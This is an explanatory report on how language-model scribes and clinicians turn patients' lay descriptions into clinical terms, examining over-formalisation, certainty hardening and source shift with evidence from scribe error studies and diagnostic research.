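# Over-formalisation and silent inference when language models turn patients' words into medical terms

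## What happens when software turns a patient's words into a clinical note?

Patients describe illness in ordinary language, but medical records mostly use professional terms. If a patient says "my chest goes tight", the record may read "chest tightness", "dyspnoea" or "angina", depending on who wrote it and what they took the patient to mean. A *lay expression* is the patient's own wording for a symptom or event. A *clinical term* is a word or phrase with a professional definition. *Conversion* means replacing a lay expression with a clinical term, whether a person or a model does it. Clinicians have always converted as they write. In the past few years, large language models, which are programs that learn from huge bodies of text to produce new text, have begun to do it too, often before the clinician has typed anything.

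Most conversions do no harm and many help. Trouble starts with *over-formalisation*, a conversion whose clinical term asserts something the patient's words do not support. Take an invented patient, who says:

> "I get dizzy when I stand up, my chest goes tight now and then, and I've been pretty down since my dad died. I don't think I've had a fever."

A note could put this faithfully, or it could over-formalise it:

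| Patient's words | Faithful version | Over-formalised version |
|---|---|---|
| dizzy when I stand up | Reports dizziness on standing | Orthostatic hypotension |
| chest goes tight now and then | Occasional chest tightness | Intermittent angina |
| pretty down since my dad died | Low mood since father's death | Depression |
| I don't think I've had a fever | Does not think they have had a fever | Afebrile |

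Orthostatic hypotension is a fall in blood pressure on standing, angina is chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle, and afebrile means without fever. The wording in the right-hand column would look normal in any medical chart.

### Where conversion happens

The most familiar software of this kind is the *ambient scribe*, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of US physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Hospitals have moved faster than individual doctors. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reported that by June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, belonged to a health system that had installed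 an ambient tool or was installing one. British figures conflict. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, by Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of 598 general practitioners currently used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations, while *Ambient AI in primary care* put current use at 14% of 1,003 in August 2025. Growth in use and differences in who chose to respond may each explain part of the gap.

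Patients use intake chatbots and symptom checkers at an earlier stage, with no clinician in the conversation. There is little evidence on how these tools word patients' complaints. Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, mention in passing that clinicians have seen ChatGPT translate a complaint of "pins and needles" in the arms into paraesthesia (the clinical term for such tingling) and then suggest causes.

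Drug-safety work also needs this conversion, because reports of side effects arrive in patients' language and somebody has to attach a standard term to each one before anyone can count them. Azam, Jiang and Bernard (2026), in *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*, list the detection of adverse drug reactions among its uses, though their own test used 102 phrases from tweets about COVID-19 symptoms. They told seven language models to return one standard term for each phrase, with no other text, and then looked up the nearest concept in a medical database. This produced the right concept for 88% to 98% of the phrases, depending on the model, compared with 24% for exact text matching. "Fought for breath" became "dyspnea", and "temp drifted up into the 99s" became "fever". The paper presents both as appropriate, but the fever is arguable because many clinicians do not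 use the word below 100.4 °F (38 °C), and a one-term answer cannot express that doubt.

Conversion can also happen between two calls to a model, where nobody has to read the result. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) found that all twelve open models they tested answered medical-exam cases less accurately when the case was in a patient's voice than in a clinician's. So they had the models first rewrite the patient's account as a third-person clinical vignette, then answer from the rewrite. In the rewriting prompt, they told the models to include every symptom with its timing, every number, all history and all remedies, and to drop money worries, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. The models were also told to add nothing and suggest no diagnosis. The answering call doesn't include the patient's own words, so the model has to take the rewrite as given.

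### From recording to signature

Scribes from different makers follow much the same steps. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) describes one scribe, Abridge, in unusual detail.

The process begins with an audio recording of the visit. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* describes a paediatric deployment of Abridge in which caregivers gave verbal consent and clinicians then recorded the visit on their own phones. Speech recognition turns the recording into a verbatim transcript. On Abridge's internal benchmark, this step makes about one error for every eight words, though it captures 97% of medical terms.

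The software also has to work out who said what, which engineers call diarisation. Note Buddy, the scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, identifies speakers and languages word by word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Speaker labels matter because the same words, such as "some chest pain", can be a question from the doctor or a symptom reported by the patient. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask whether users can correct a wrongly assigned speaker. Abridge's users can read the transcript but cannot edit it.

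Next, a language model writes the draft. Because the transcript is verbatim, the software does nearly all of its conversion at this step. Abridge gives the model the transcript along with notes from earlier visits, existing diagnoses and the diagnosis for the current visit, so a clinical term in the draft may come from an old record rather than from anything the patient said that day. Filters and other models then check the draft for claims that the transcript does not support, and revise or remove some of them.

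Finally, the clinician sees the draft beside the transcript and can highlight any passage to find the speech behind it. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, which makes it part of the medical record. The amount of editing varies a good deal. In the health network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians who accepted AI-written content kept on average 83% of its text unmodified, and they accepted a larger share as they gained experience with the tool. The network keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days, after which the signed note is normally the only remaining account of the conversation.

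### The four parts of a note

Many clinical notes follow a format known as SOAP, after its four parts. The *subjective* part records what the patient says, including symptoms, their history and any worries. The *objective* part records what the clinician observes or measures, including the physical examination and test results. The *assessment* is the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, and the *plan* is what to do about it. Abridge's headings differ slightly. History of Present Illness corresponds to the subjective part, Physical Exam and Results correspond to the objective part, and Assessment & Plan combines the other two.

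The same word means different things in different sections of a clinical note. "Wheeze" under subjective means that the patient has noticed a whistling breath, perhaps at night or last month. Under objective, it means that a clinician heard one through a stethoscope at this visit. In the assessment, it names a problem that needs an explanation, and in the plan it may be only a warning sign ("return if wheeze recurs"). A model drafting the note must therefore choose both a term and a section for every symptom, and it can put the right term in the wrong section.

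### Why anyone wants conversion

Records that kept every patient's phrasing would be hard to search. The tweets in Azam and colleagues' test set include "breathing has become a full-time job" and the misspelling "breathleness", and a search for the medical term "dyspnoea" would find neither. A doctor looking for every breathless patient on a new drug needs their records to use the same term.

Several large vocabularies can supply that word. The Unified Medical Language System, maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, gathers synonyms from nearly 190 vocabularies and gives each concept a single identifier. Its sources include the International Classification of Diseases, whose codes are used for much billing and health statistics; SNOMED CT, a detailed terminology for health records; and the Consumer Health Vocabulary, a dictionary that links lay expressions to their professional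 equivalents. The Consumer Health Vocabulary was last updated in 2011, which is one reason researchers now use language models for the expressions it lacks.

NHS England lists structured, searchable information as a benefit of connecting scribes to patient records, and says a scribe may link terms to clinical codes. Medical terms are also shorter. "Afebrile" is quicker for a busy reader than a sentence about whether the patient thinks they have had a temperature. These benefits matter, and a rule that notes must quote patients verbatim would lose all of them.

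### Names for what can go wrong

Suppose another patient says, "I came out in spots the week I started the amoxicillin." Statement A *entails* statement B if B must be true whenever A is. The patient's sentence entails that the spots and the antibiotic began in the same week, but not that the antibiotic caused the spots. A reader who decides that it did has made a *clinical inference*, a conclusion about cause, diagnosis or finding that is drawn from the patient's words but not stated in them.

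The inference may be reasonable. "Rash, possibly from amoxicillin" is an inference, and "possibly" shows the next reader that it is one. "Amoxicillin rash" is a *silent inference*, a clinical inference written as a report or an observation, with nothing to mark it as a conclusion. A silent inference can also be in everyday language, such as "the antibiotic gave her spots". Over-formalisation is silent inference through the choice of a medical term. If the note had said "urticaria", it would have recorded raised, itchy weals, which the patient never mentioned.

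*Certainty hardening* turns a tentative statement into a definite one, or a plan into a completed action, as when the doctor says "we may switch you to something else" and the note reads "antibiotic changed". *Source shift* means recording what a patient reported as something a clinician observed or measured, as when the patient describes spots that faded before the visit and the note lists a rash under the examination. An *omission* is information that the consultation established but the note leaves out, such as the patient's breathing having stayed normal throughout. To find such errors in thousands of notes, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to compare each note with its transcript and report errors.

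### What clinicians change in the draft

The largest comparison of drafts with finished notes suggests that some of the formal terms in a signed note come from the clinician rather than the software. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of note sections, each made up of Abridge's draft and the clinician's final text. The pairs came from 34,726 encounters at the University of California, Irvine's health system between December 2023 and April 2025, and 241 clinicians wrote the final versions.

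To find substitutions, they built a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical terms, drawing on the Consumer Health Vocabulary and newer plain-language lists. They counted a substitution when a lay term in a section's draft was missing from that section's final text and the paired clinical term was new in the final text. For example, a section that lost "high blood pressure" and gained "hypertension" would qualify.

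The search found 7,576 such events, in 5.8% of the sections. Many were bland, such as "therapy" becoming "treatment" (99 sections), "medication" becoming "drug" (96) and "doctor" becoming "clinician" (58). Substitutions with more diagnostic content were rarer: "degenerative arthritis" became "osteoarthritis" in 20 sections, "sugar" became "glucose" in 19, "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in 10, and "brittle bones" became "osteoporosis" in one. The researchers then removed variants of the same word and overly general terms, and kept only pairs that recurred often enough to report, which left 51 pairs and 1,156 events. Assessment & Plan sections accounted for 59% of all the events but only 34% of the sections.

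So clinicians do part of the formalising themselves, though how much is harder to say. The rule misses any conversion that the dictionary does not list, and it would wrongly count a section that dropped "sugar" from one sentence and gained "glucose" in an unrelated one. Because the dictionary treats the two terms in a pair as equivalent, the method cannot identify which conversions are over-formalised. Cho and colleagues also had no transcripts in the comparison, so they could not see what the model had already converted between speech and draft. That may be a lot, since the drafts contained about 4.5 million matches for clinical terms against 3.8 million for lay ones, although some of the clinical terms will have come from the doctor's side of the conversation. Anyone who compares only the transcript with the signed note has the opposite problem, and will attribute to the software terms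 that the clinician put in.

Swapping words was a small part of the editing. The paper reports that the substitutions made up 1.2% of all deletions of lay terms, but its own section counts imply a figure closer to 0.7%. The clinicians mostly cut text, and between draft and final note the number of lay terms fell by 28% and the number of clinical terms by 29%.

Clinicians also differed widely in how much they edited the drafts. The researchers sorted the 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each into three groups. Most, 175, were moderate editors, who left the terminology untouched in about one section in eighteen. Another 28 edited heavily enough to suggest that they were restructuring the drafts wholesale, and specialty did not reliably predict which clinicians were in this group. The remaining four changed no terminology in any section, so all the model's terms went into the record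 unchanged.

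## How can a more formal word change what the patient said?

To find out whether a substitution changed the meaning, someone has to work out which patients each wording could describe, because a dictionary of paired terms, like the one Cho and colleagues used, cannot show this.

### A test for added meaning

Let u be the patient's utterance and t the clinical term that replaces it. S(u) is the set of states the patient could be in if u is true, and S(t) is the corresponding set for t.

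- The term adds nothing if S(u) ⊆ S(t): every state compatible with the words is also compatible with the term.
- The term loses nothing if S(t) ⊆ S(u): every state compatible with the term is also compatible with the words.

The first condition is met when the patient's words entail the term, and over-formalisation is a failure to meet it. A single counterexample, meaning a possible patient who could truthfully have said the words but to whom the term does not apply, is enough to prove a failure.

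"Pins and needles" and "paraesthesia", the pair Mama and colleagues mention, roughly meet both conditions. Anyone with pins and needles has paraesthesia. The reverse is slightly less exact, because doctors also use the term for burning or prickling that a patient might describe differently. "My chest goes tight" and "angina" fail the first condition, since asthma or a panic attack can also make a chest feel tight. They also fail the second, since angina is sometimes felt only in the jaw or arm.

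A term can also meet the first condition and still make a poor note. If a patient reports "burning behind my breastbone after a curry" and the note reads "chest pain", the note omits the details that pointed towards acid reflux, even though nothing in it is false.

The test needs two refinements before it works on real notes. First, u has to include everything the consultation established. If a nurse has just measured a large fall in the patient's blood pressure on standing, "orthostatic hypotension" adds no information. Second, a "state" has to include what people observed as well as the patient's physical condition. Otherwise "I haven't got a temperature" and "afebrile on examination" would describe the same set of states, and the test would not detect that the second phrase implies a measurement nobody took.

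### How the meaning changes

The medical term is often more specific than the patient's word. *Vertigo* is a false sense that you or the room is moving. People say "dizzy" for that, for feeling faint, and for being unsteady on their feet, so a writer who changes "dizzy" to "vertigo" has picked one of at least three sensations.

Other terms turn a symptom into a disease. A patient who feels "down" is describing a mood, whereas a diagnosis of depression requires several symptoms that last for weeks. The change is hard to spot because "depression" is also an everyday word for low spirits. A patient may see nothing wrong with a note that the next doctor reads as a diagnosis.

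Some medical terms imply a cause. Replacing "tight chest" with "angina" adds one, and so does replacing "pain down my leg" with "sciatica", which implies an irritated nerve. The writer may not notice adding a cause, because it is part of the term's meaning.

A more formal word can also easily make a tentative statement sound definite (certainty hardening). When a patient says "I might have blacked out for a second", the word "might" expresses doubt. Clinical notes consist largely of noun phrases, and "syncope", the clinical term for a faint, has no tentative form, so the doubt is lost unless the writer adds "possible".

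A more formal word can also change the polarity of a negative answer. Clinicians conventionally write "denies fever" when a patient says they have not had one. English speakers usually say "I don't think I've had a fever" to mean "I think I haven't", a habit that linguists call neg-raising. But a patient who has no idea can use the same sentence, and writing "denies fever" records both answers as a plain no. It does more harm when nobody asked about fever and the writer takes the patient's silence as a no.

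A more formal word can change where information seems to come from, even when the patient is right. For example, a model might turn "No fever, I think", which is a recollection, into "afebrile", which normally refers to a temperature reading. The patient's temperature may well have been normal, but the next clinician will believe that somebody checked it.

A more formal wording can also add times and quantities the patient never gave. This is obvious when "a while" becomes "three weeks", or "a few drinks at the weekend" becomes "six units weekly". It is less obvious when a medical term includes a time limit in its definition. Doctors usually reserve "chronic cough" for an adult cough lasting more than eight weeks, so a writer who uses it for "I've had this cough for ages" has added a minimum duration.

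Finally, a conversion can lose information. "It's like someone sitting on me" becomes "chest pressure", and "I think it's the damp in my flat" is often left out. The patient's explanation records an exposure and a worry that a clinician might want to follow up, even though it may be wrong. Such losses break only the second condition, so they are not over-formalisation, though the two often occur together. Information can also be left out deliberately, as in Singh and colleagues' rewriting prompt.

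### The invented patient, phrase by phrase

Each of the four formal terms suggested earlier for the invented patient fails both conditions, as the counterexamples in the table show.

| Words and formal term | Fits the words but not the term | Fits the term but not the words |
|---|---|---|
| "dizzy when I stand up" → orthostatic hypotension | Dizzy on standing, with steady blood pressure | Pressure falls on standing, but the patient feels nothing |
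| "chest goes tight now and then" → intermittent angina | Tightness from asthma | Pain from the heart, felt only in the jaw |
| "pretty down since my dad died" → depression | Grieving, but sleeping, eating and working as usual | Loss of interest in everything, with no bereavement |
| "I don't think I've had a fever" → afebrile | Feverish without noticing | Normal temperature now, shivering with fever last night |

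The last phrase changes the most in a single word. "Afebrile" removes the patient's doubt, moves the claim from the past few days to the present and presents a memory as a measurement.

Even careful writers can add meaning to the phrase about the father. "Since" gives a time, and the patient probably also means a cause but doesn't state one. "Low mood since father's death" keeps that ambiguity. "Low mood secondary to bereavement" asserts a cause and so fails the first condition, although it is kinder and more plausible than "depression". A clinician may be right to infer the cause, but that inference goes beyond what the patient said.

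"Occasional chest tightness" and "intermittent chest tightness" both meet the two conditions. "Intermittent" is a harmless formal word here because it means much the same as "now and then", so all the added meaning comes from "angina".

### How often would "angina" be wrong?

Containment is a yes-or-no test, so a term fails it whether it is wrong for one patient in a hundred or for ninety. The size of the error depends on how common each cause is. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 11 studies of about 6,500 patients who went to a general practice or similar clinic with chest pain. In the five studies with a low risk of bias that counted coronary heart disease of any kind, it caused between 9.7% and 14.8% of cases. The results varied too much to pool, so a range is the best available figure.

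If a tool wrote "angina" for 1,000 such patients, coronary disease would be the cause in 97 to 148 of them, and the term would be wrong for the other 852 to 903. This counts heart attacks as correct. If only stable coronary disease counts, which caused 6.6% to 11.2% of cases, the term would be wrong for 888 to 934 patients. "Chest wall pain" would be right more often, since pain from the muscles and joints of the chest accounted for 24.5% to 49.8% of cases, but it would also fail the containment test.

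However, the invented patient said "tight", and not just "painful". Two of the five studies explicitly recruited people with tightness or discomfort as well as pain, and found coronary disease in 9.7% and 11.8% of them, towards the bottom of the range. But both studies grouped all the descriptions together, so they can't isolate the effect of the word "tight".

Likelihood ratios give a better estimate. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a disease, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. Haasenritter, Stanze and colleagues (2012), in *Does the patient with chest pain have a coronary heart disease?*, combined 172 studies and found a ratio of 1.34 for "visceral" pain, which is deep and hard to locate. A 14.8% chance is odds of 0.148 ÷ 0.852, or about 0.174. Multiplying that by 1.34 gives odds of 0.233,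 a probability of about 19%.

Aerts, Minalu and colleagues (2017) studied wording closer to the patient's in *Pooled individual patient data from five countries*. They combined the records of 3,099 primary-care patients and, after adjusting for age, exertion and other findings, found that pain that "feels like pressure" had an odds ratio of 1.90 for coronary disease. An adjusted odds ratio is only a rough substitute for a likelihood ratio.

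| What the writer knows | Probability of coronary disease | How often "angina" would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain in primary care | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| The pain is "visceral" (ratio 1.34) | 13–19% | 81–87% |
| The pain feels like pressure (ratio 1.90, rough) | 17–25% | 75–83% |
| A clinician classes it as "typical angina" (ratio 2.36) | 20–29% | 71–80% |
| The patient scores 2 or more on the Aerts rule | 35–43% | 57–65% |

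"Typical angina", in the fourth row, is a pattern of symptoms in which discomfort behind the breastbone comes on with exertion or stress and eases with rest or medication. Some clinicians use "angina" loosely for that pattern, whatever its cause. Even this looser meaning would not justify the conversion, because the invented patient did not mention exertion or relief. The ratio of 2.36 comes mostly from hospital patients, so it may not apply exactly in general practice.

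The rule in the last row gives one point each for older age, a history of coronary disease, pain on exertion, pain that feels like pressure and a doctor's first impression that something serious is wrong. It subtracts a point if pressing on the chest reproduces the pain. Pressure was the weakest of the six predictors. A history of coronary disease had an odds ratio of 5.64 and older age one of 4.19, but the invented patient mentions neither. In the two studies that could test the full rule, the probability of coronary disease below two points was 2% and 4%. So the word "tight" barely changes the odds, and somebody still has to ask about the facts that would change them more.

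In a hospital, however, "angina" would be right about half the time for the same complaint. Haasenritter and colleagues report a median of 52% for stable coronary disease in studies drawn overwhelmingly from emergency departments and specialist care.

General practitioners usually don't record a cause when a patient first reports chest pain. *Prognosis of undiagnosed chest pain* (Jordan, Timmis and colleagues, 2017) examined the first recorded chest pain of 172,180 British adults with no earlier cardiovascular disease, excluding anyone immediately diagnosed with a heart attack. The record gave no cause for 72.4% of them, a non-coronary cause for 22.8% and angina for 4.8%. The coding system had an entry for "tight chest pain" that implies no cause, so a faithful formal term was available.

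The danger of missing a fatal heart problem is a reason to investigate chest tightness, but not to record it as "angina", even if that could be seen as the safer mistake. Jordan and colleagues found that two thirds of the heart attacks during follow-up happened to patients whose first record gave no cause, mainly because that group was so large. Aerts and colleagues argue for a low threshold for action, because treating a healthy heart does little harm compared with neglecting a diseased one. A doctor can request an urgent heart tracing for "chest tightness, cause unknown" just as well as for "angina", and the first wording keeps the other causes in view.

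### When the patient's own word is unsteady

S(u) has so far been treated as fixed, but the feelings that "tight" or "dizzy" describes may depend on who says the word. Aerts and colleagues note as a limitation that the exact meaning of the questions about symptoms may have differed between the languages and cultures of their five studies.

Researchers have tested this problem directly for dizziness. Doctors have traditionally sorted dizzy patients by the kind of sensation they report. In *Taking the History From a Dizzy Patient*, Newman-Toker, Guardabascio and colleagues (2007) summarise the teaching that vertigo points to the balance organs of the inner ear, near-fainting to the heart and circulation, unsteadiness to the nervous system, and anything vaguer to a psychiatric or metabolic cause. Under that scheme, whoever chooses the word for the sensation strongly influences the diagnosis.

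*Imprecision in patient reports of dizziness symptom quality* (2007) examined whether patients can supply the right word. In the summer of 2005, researchers interviewed consecutive adults at two city emergency departments. Of 1,342 people screened, 872 had been dizzy, light-headed or off-balance in the past week or had previously had trouble with it. The interviewers asked each about the sensation in four ways: an open question, a list from which they could choose several types, a request for the single best description, and direct questions about particular sensations.

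Patients' answers were inconsistent. On the list, 62% chose more than one type of dizziness, and 54% left out at least one type that they had just described in their own words. When asked again for the single best description about six minutes later, 52% gave a different one. Of the 218 patients who had not mentioned vertigo, spinning or motion in any of the first three formats, 70% said yes when an interviewer asked directly about "spinning or motion".

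The questions may explain some of this. A person who feels both faint and unsteady can honestly name either when forced to choose, and more than half of the 872 did not consider dizziness even part of their reason for coming in. But even when both answers are honest, a converter that needs a single term cannot capture them both. The 70% figure is a particular problem for a scribe, because a doctor may suggest "spinning?" and the patient may agree. "Vertigo" would then look like a faithful record of the conversation, even though the patient might have agreed just as readily to something else.

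Patients were much better at reporting how long the dizziness lasted and what set it off, and those answers were clear, consistent and reliable. In *TiTrATE*, Newman-Toker and Edlow (2015) later called diagnosis by type of dizziness flawed and proposed using timing, triggers and a targeted examination instead. The informative part of "dizzy when I stand up" is therefore "when I stand up". A note that reads "vertigo" replaces the unreliable word "dizzy" with a more formal one and omits the trigger.

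### Words for distress

Medicine has no exact equivalent for "thinking too much". The phrase is an *idiom of distress*, which the anthropologist Mark Nichter defined as a "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress". In *Thinking too much*, Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues (2015) reviewed 138 publications on this phrase and similar ones, most of them from Africa and Southeast Asia. The idioms usually referred to brooding, intrusive or anxious thoughts and overlapped to varying degrees with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

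People also used the phrase for different kinds of thing. In 48 of the publications it was mainly a symptom of some wider trouble, in 38 an illness in itself, and in 27 the cause of another illness. Another 18 reported more than one of these uses. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 recognises part of this range. According to *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa*, it lists the Shona version, *kufungisisa*, both as an idiom of distress and as an explanation of what caused an illness.

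Under the containment test, "thinking too much" does not entail "depression", and Kaiser and colleagues warn against reading the phrase as another name for a psychiatric disorder. It does not entail "low mood" either, because the patient has not mentioned mood. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups* describes a 2007 comparison in which British Pakistani patients were more likely than white British patients to speak of "too much thinking". According to the same review, repetitive negative thinking is not among the symptoms of depression in ICD-11, the current International Classification of Diseases. A converter that picks the nearest listed symptom will therefore record something the patient didn't say.

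Losing part of what a patient said can be as serious as adding to it. Kaiser and colleagues cite work in Sri Lanka in which local idioms predicted people's functioning better than a standard trauma scale and a depression questionnaire did alone. The idioms held information that the formal measures missed. In Liberia, humanitarian organisations relabelled a local syndrome called Open Mole as post-traumatic stress disorder. The anthropologist who studied this concluded that they had invalidated the accounts of suffering and loss that people expressed through the syndrome.

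### When the patient uses the medical word

A difference in meaning may be hardest to notice when the patient has already used a medical term, such as "migraine" or "stroke", because there seems to be nothing to convert. Keselman (2014), in *Bridging Medical and Lay Health Languages*, reported that her team searched 12 million queries to a health website and posts from 25 message boards for lay concepts that professional vocabularies could not express, and found only 17. She thought it was probably ubiquitous for lay people and professionals to use the same term for different concepts, and that this problem was hard to identify and fix.

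Doctors who say "chronic" often mean persistent, while many other people take it to mean severe, according to a report by Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners quoted in *Doctors must avoid jargon when talking to patients, royal college says* (Rimmer, 2014). A patient who reports "chronic" back pain may therefore have hurt their back yesterday. *Ranking Medical Terms to Support Expansion of Lay Language Resources* describes how the Consumer Health Vocabulary links "low blood sugar level" to "hypoglycemia", and the two do match as dictionary entries. But someone who says they get "low blood sugar" before lunch may only mean that they feel shaky and hungry, and may never have tested their blood sugar.

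Doctors don't always agree on what the words mean either. *Pictograms to Provide a Better Understanding of Gastroesophageal Reflux Symptoms*, a study of Chinese speakers, found that 20 of 34 healthy people without medical training and 22 of 30 doctors who were not specialists in digestive disease understood "regurgitation" correctly. All 45 patients with reflux disease understood it, which suggests that people can learn the vocabulary from having the illness.

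In conversation, people can correct such misunderstandings. Consolandi, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The TouCAN Codebook*, studied 32 transcripts of Italian consultations about pancreatic cancer. One patient took "lesion" to mean an open wound until the doctor explained that it was a growth. In another visit, a doctor asked about allergies, the patient's partner mentioned seasonal ones, and the doctor said he meant drug allergies. The participants eventually cleared up every kind of misunderstanding the researchers identified, except where a doctor had given an evasive answer. A misunderstanding that first arises in the note can be corrected only if someone who was present reads the note and notices the error.

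Evidence on migraine complicates the rule that a patient's diagnosis is only a report. *The HUNT4 study* (Hagen, Åsberg and colleagues, 2019) compared Norwegians' answers to a health questionnaire with later interviews by headache specialists. Of the 43 people who had said they had ever had migraine, the doctors confirmed it in 42. Of the 180 who had said they hadn't, 29 turned out to have had it. In that group, it would have been safe to record a yes as "history of migraine", but recording a no as "no history of migraine" would have been wrong for about one in six of the people who gave that answer.

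The study does not show that patients' diagnoses are generally sound, because only 19% of the people invited took part, and some who said yes may have been repeating what a doctor had once told them. Patients' use of a slightly narrower label, "menstrual migraine", was far less informative. In *Validation of diagnostic ICHD-3 criteria for menstrual migraine*, Verhagen, Spaink and colleagues (2022) had 607 women with migraine keep electronic diaries. About two thirds met the criteria for menstrual migraine, and the proportion was about the same whether or not they had said at the start that they had it.

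Sometimes the patient's word comes from an earlier conversation with a clinician. In *Reasons for disagreement regarding illnesses between older patients with multimorbidity*, a general practitioner describes patients who say they have had a stroke when he can find none in their files. He traces this to a hospital stay in which doctors thought the symptoms might have been a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain, and the patient heard "You had a minor stroke". The possibility had become a diagnosis before any software was involved. "Reports being told of a minor stroke" therefore passes the containment test, while "history of stroke" fails it, even though "stroke" is the patient's own word. "Flu" is a more everyday example, since many people use it for any feverish cold, while influenza is an infection with particular viruses.

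## How often do documentation tools add to or harden what was said, and do people do the same?

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of errors in scribes' notes. In June and August 2026, the team ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes because one product wrote two versions of each. After a deliberately hostile review of every suspected error, 177 notes (31.3%) still had at least one error.

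No real patients took part. Fifty-seven consultations were recordings of British clinicians talking to actors, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted the kinds of details that scribes tend to mishandle. The planted details did not inflate the headline figure, since only 18.3% of the notes on those 30 scenarios had an error, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings.

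Fox works at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, so he has a commercial interest in showing that scribes need checking. The researchers used none of Composo's products in the measurement. They published every prompt and verdict, which lets outsiders rerun the method, but the figures for each product cannot be rechecked because they did not name the three scribes or publish the notes.

### How the researchers counted errors

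A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each note twelve times alongside its transcript. In each of eleven readings it looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for any other errors. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5 from a different developer, then checked each candidate against the full note and transcript. Both were told to refute the candidate if that was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided. About one in ten candidates survived, 618 in total.

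Several readings could turn up the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Doctors also checked two small samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study agreed with all 12 in the other sample.

### Which of the errors add to what was said?

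Fox and colleagues sorted findings with similar descriptions into 17 groups. Seven of the groups consist mainly of notes that added to what people had said, made it more definite or attributed it to a different source.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| History written as a physical examination after a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | Examination findings after a telephone call |
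| Planned tests written as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked becomes one performed in clinic that day |
| Invented or altered symptom details | 28 | 12 | Symptoms that "affect sleep", which nobody mentioned |
| Advice never given, or negatives nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | A question about whether an earlier doctor had explained aspirin's risks becomes advice given at this visit |
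| False denials | 16 | 4 | A patient with inflamed knees "denies" swelling and redness |
| Options written as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |
| Unmeasured or garbled values written as vital signs | 13 | 4 | A temperature taken at home becomes a clinic measurement |

Together these groups contain 165 findings, or 27% of the total. A consultation may have findings in more than one group, so between 12 and 53 of the 142 consultations (8% to 37%) led to at least one such error.

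The telephone calls are the clearest case of source shift. In one, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet one product's note includes a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Two of the three products made this kind of error, and the 42 findings represent about 13 distinct mistakes. These counts cannot be converted to a rate because Fox and colleagues had no reliable record of how many of the other consultations were remote.

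The planned tests and the antibiotic options are examples of certainty hardening, an error all three products made. A later doctor who reads that a patient has had a heart tracing may not order one. Fox and colleagues had a model grade the findings by clinical consequence, and it rated 44 of the 46 in these two groups as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. It rated all 42 examination findings as critical.

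Invented symptom details are harder to classify. A model might infer disturbed sleep from the rest of the patient's story, or might add it because notes about similar complaints often mention sleep. A reader of the note can't tell which happened, or even that the patient didn't report the detail. False denials are not inferences, since the patient said the opposite. Without them, the total falls to 149 findings, or 24%.

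One consultation produced an error that fitted none of the researchers' categories. A clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint.

Most of the other findings have different causes. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medicines. Some of these look like mishearing, as when Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Others are omissions, such as a note that included a prescription but not the patient's answer about allergies. Another 53 findings, all from one product, are diagnoses that the clinician gave the patient but that were missing from the note.

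The groups aren't fully distinct, because the allergy group also includes a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. The note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

The test setup probably inflated two other groups of findings, because the scribes had no patient records. In the first group, 93 findings are invented names or sexes, including "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, which replaced a patient's inaudible name. Another 44 are calendar dates that replaced words such as "yesterday". A scribe connected to a hospital's records would have the patient's name and the date of the visit. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

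### How much does the count depend on the reviewer?

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on their instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, using the same model, evidence and settings but lenient instructions. Claude was now to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

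| Reviewer | Instructions | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

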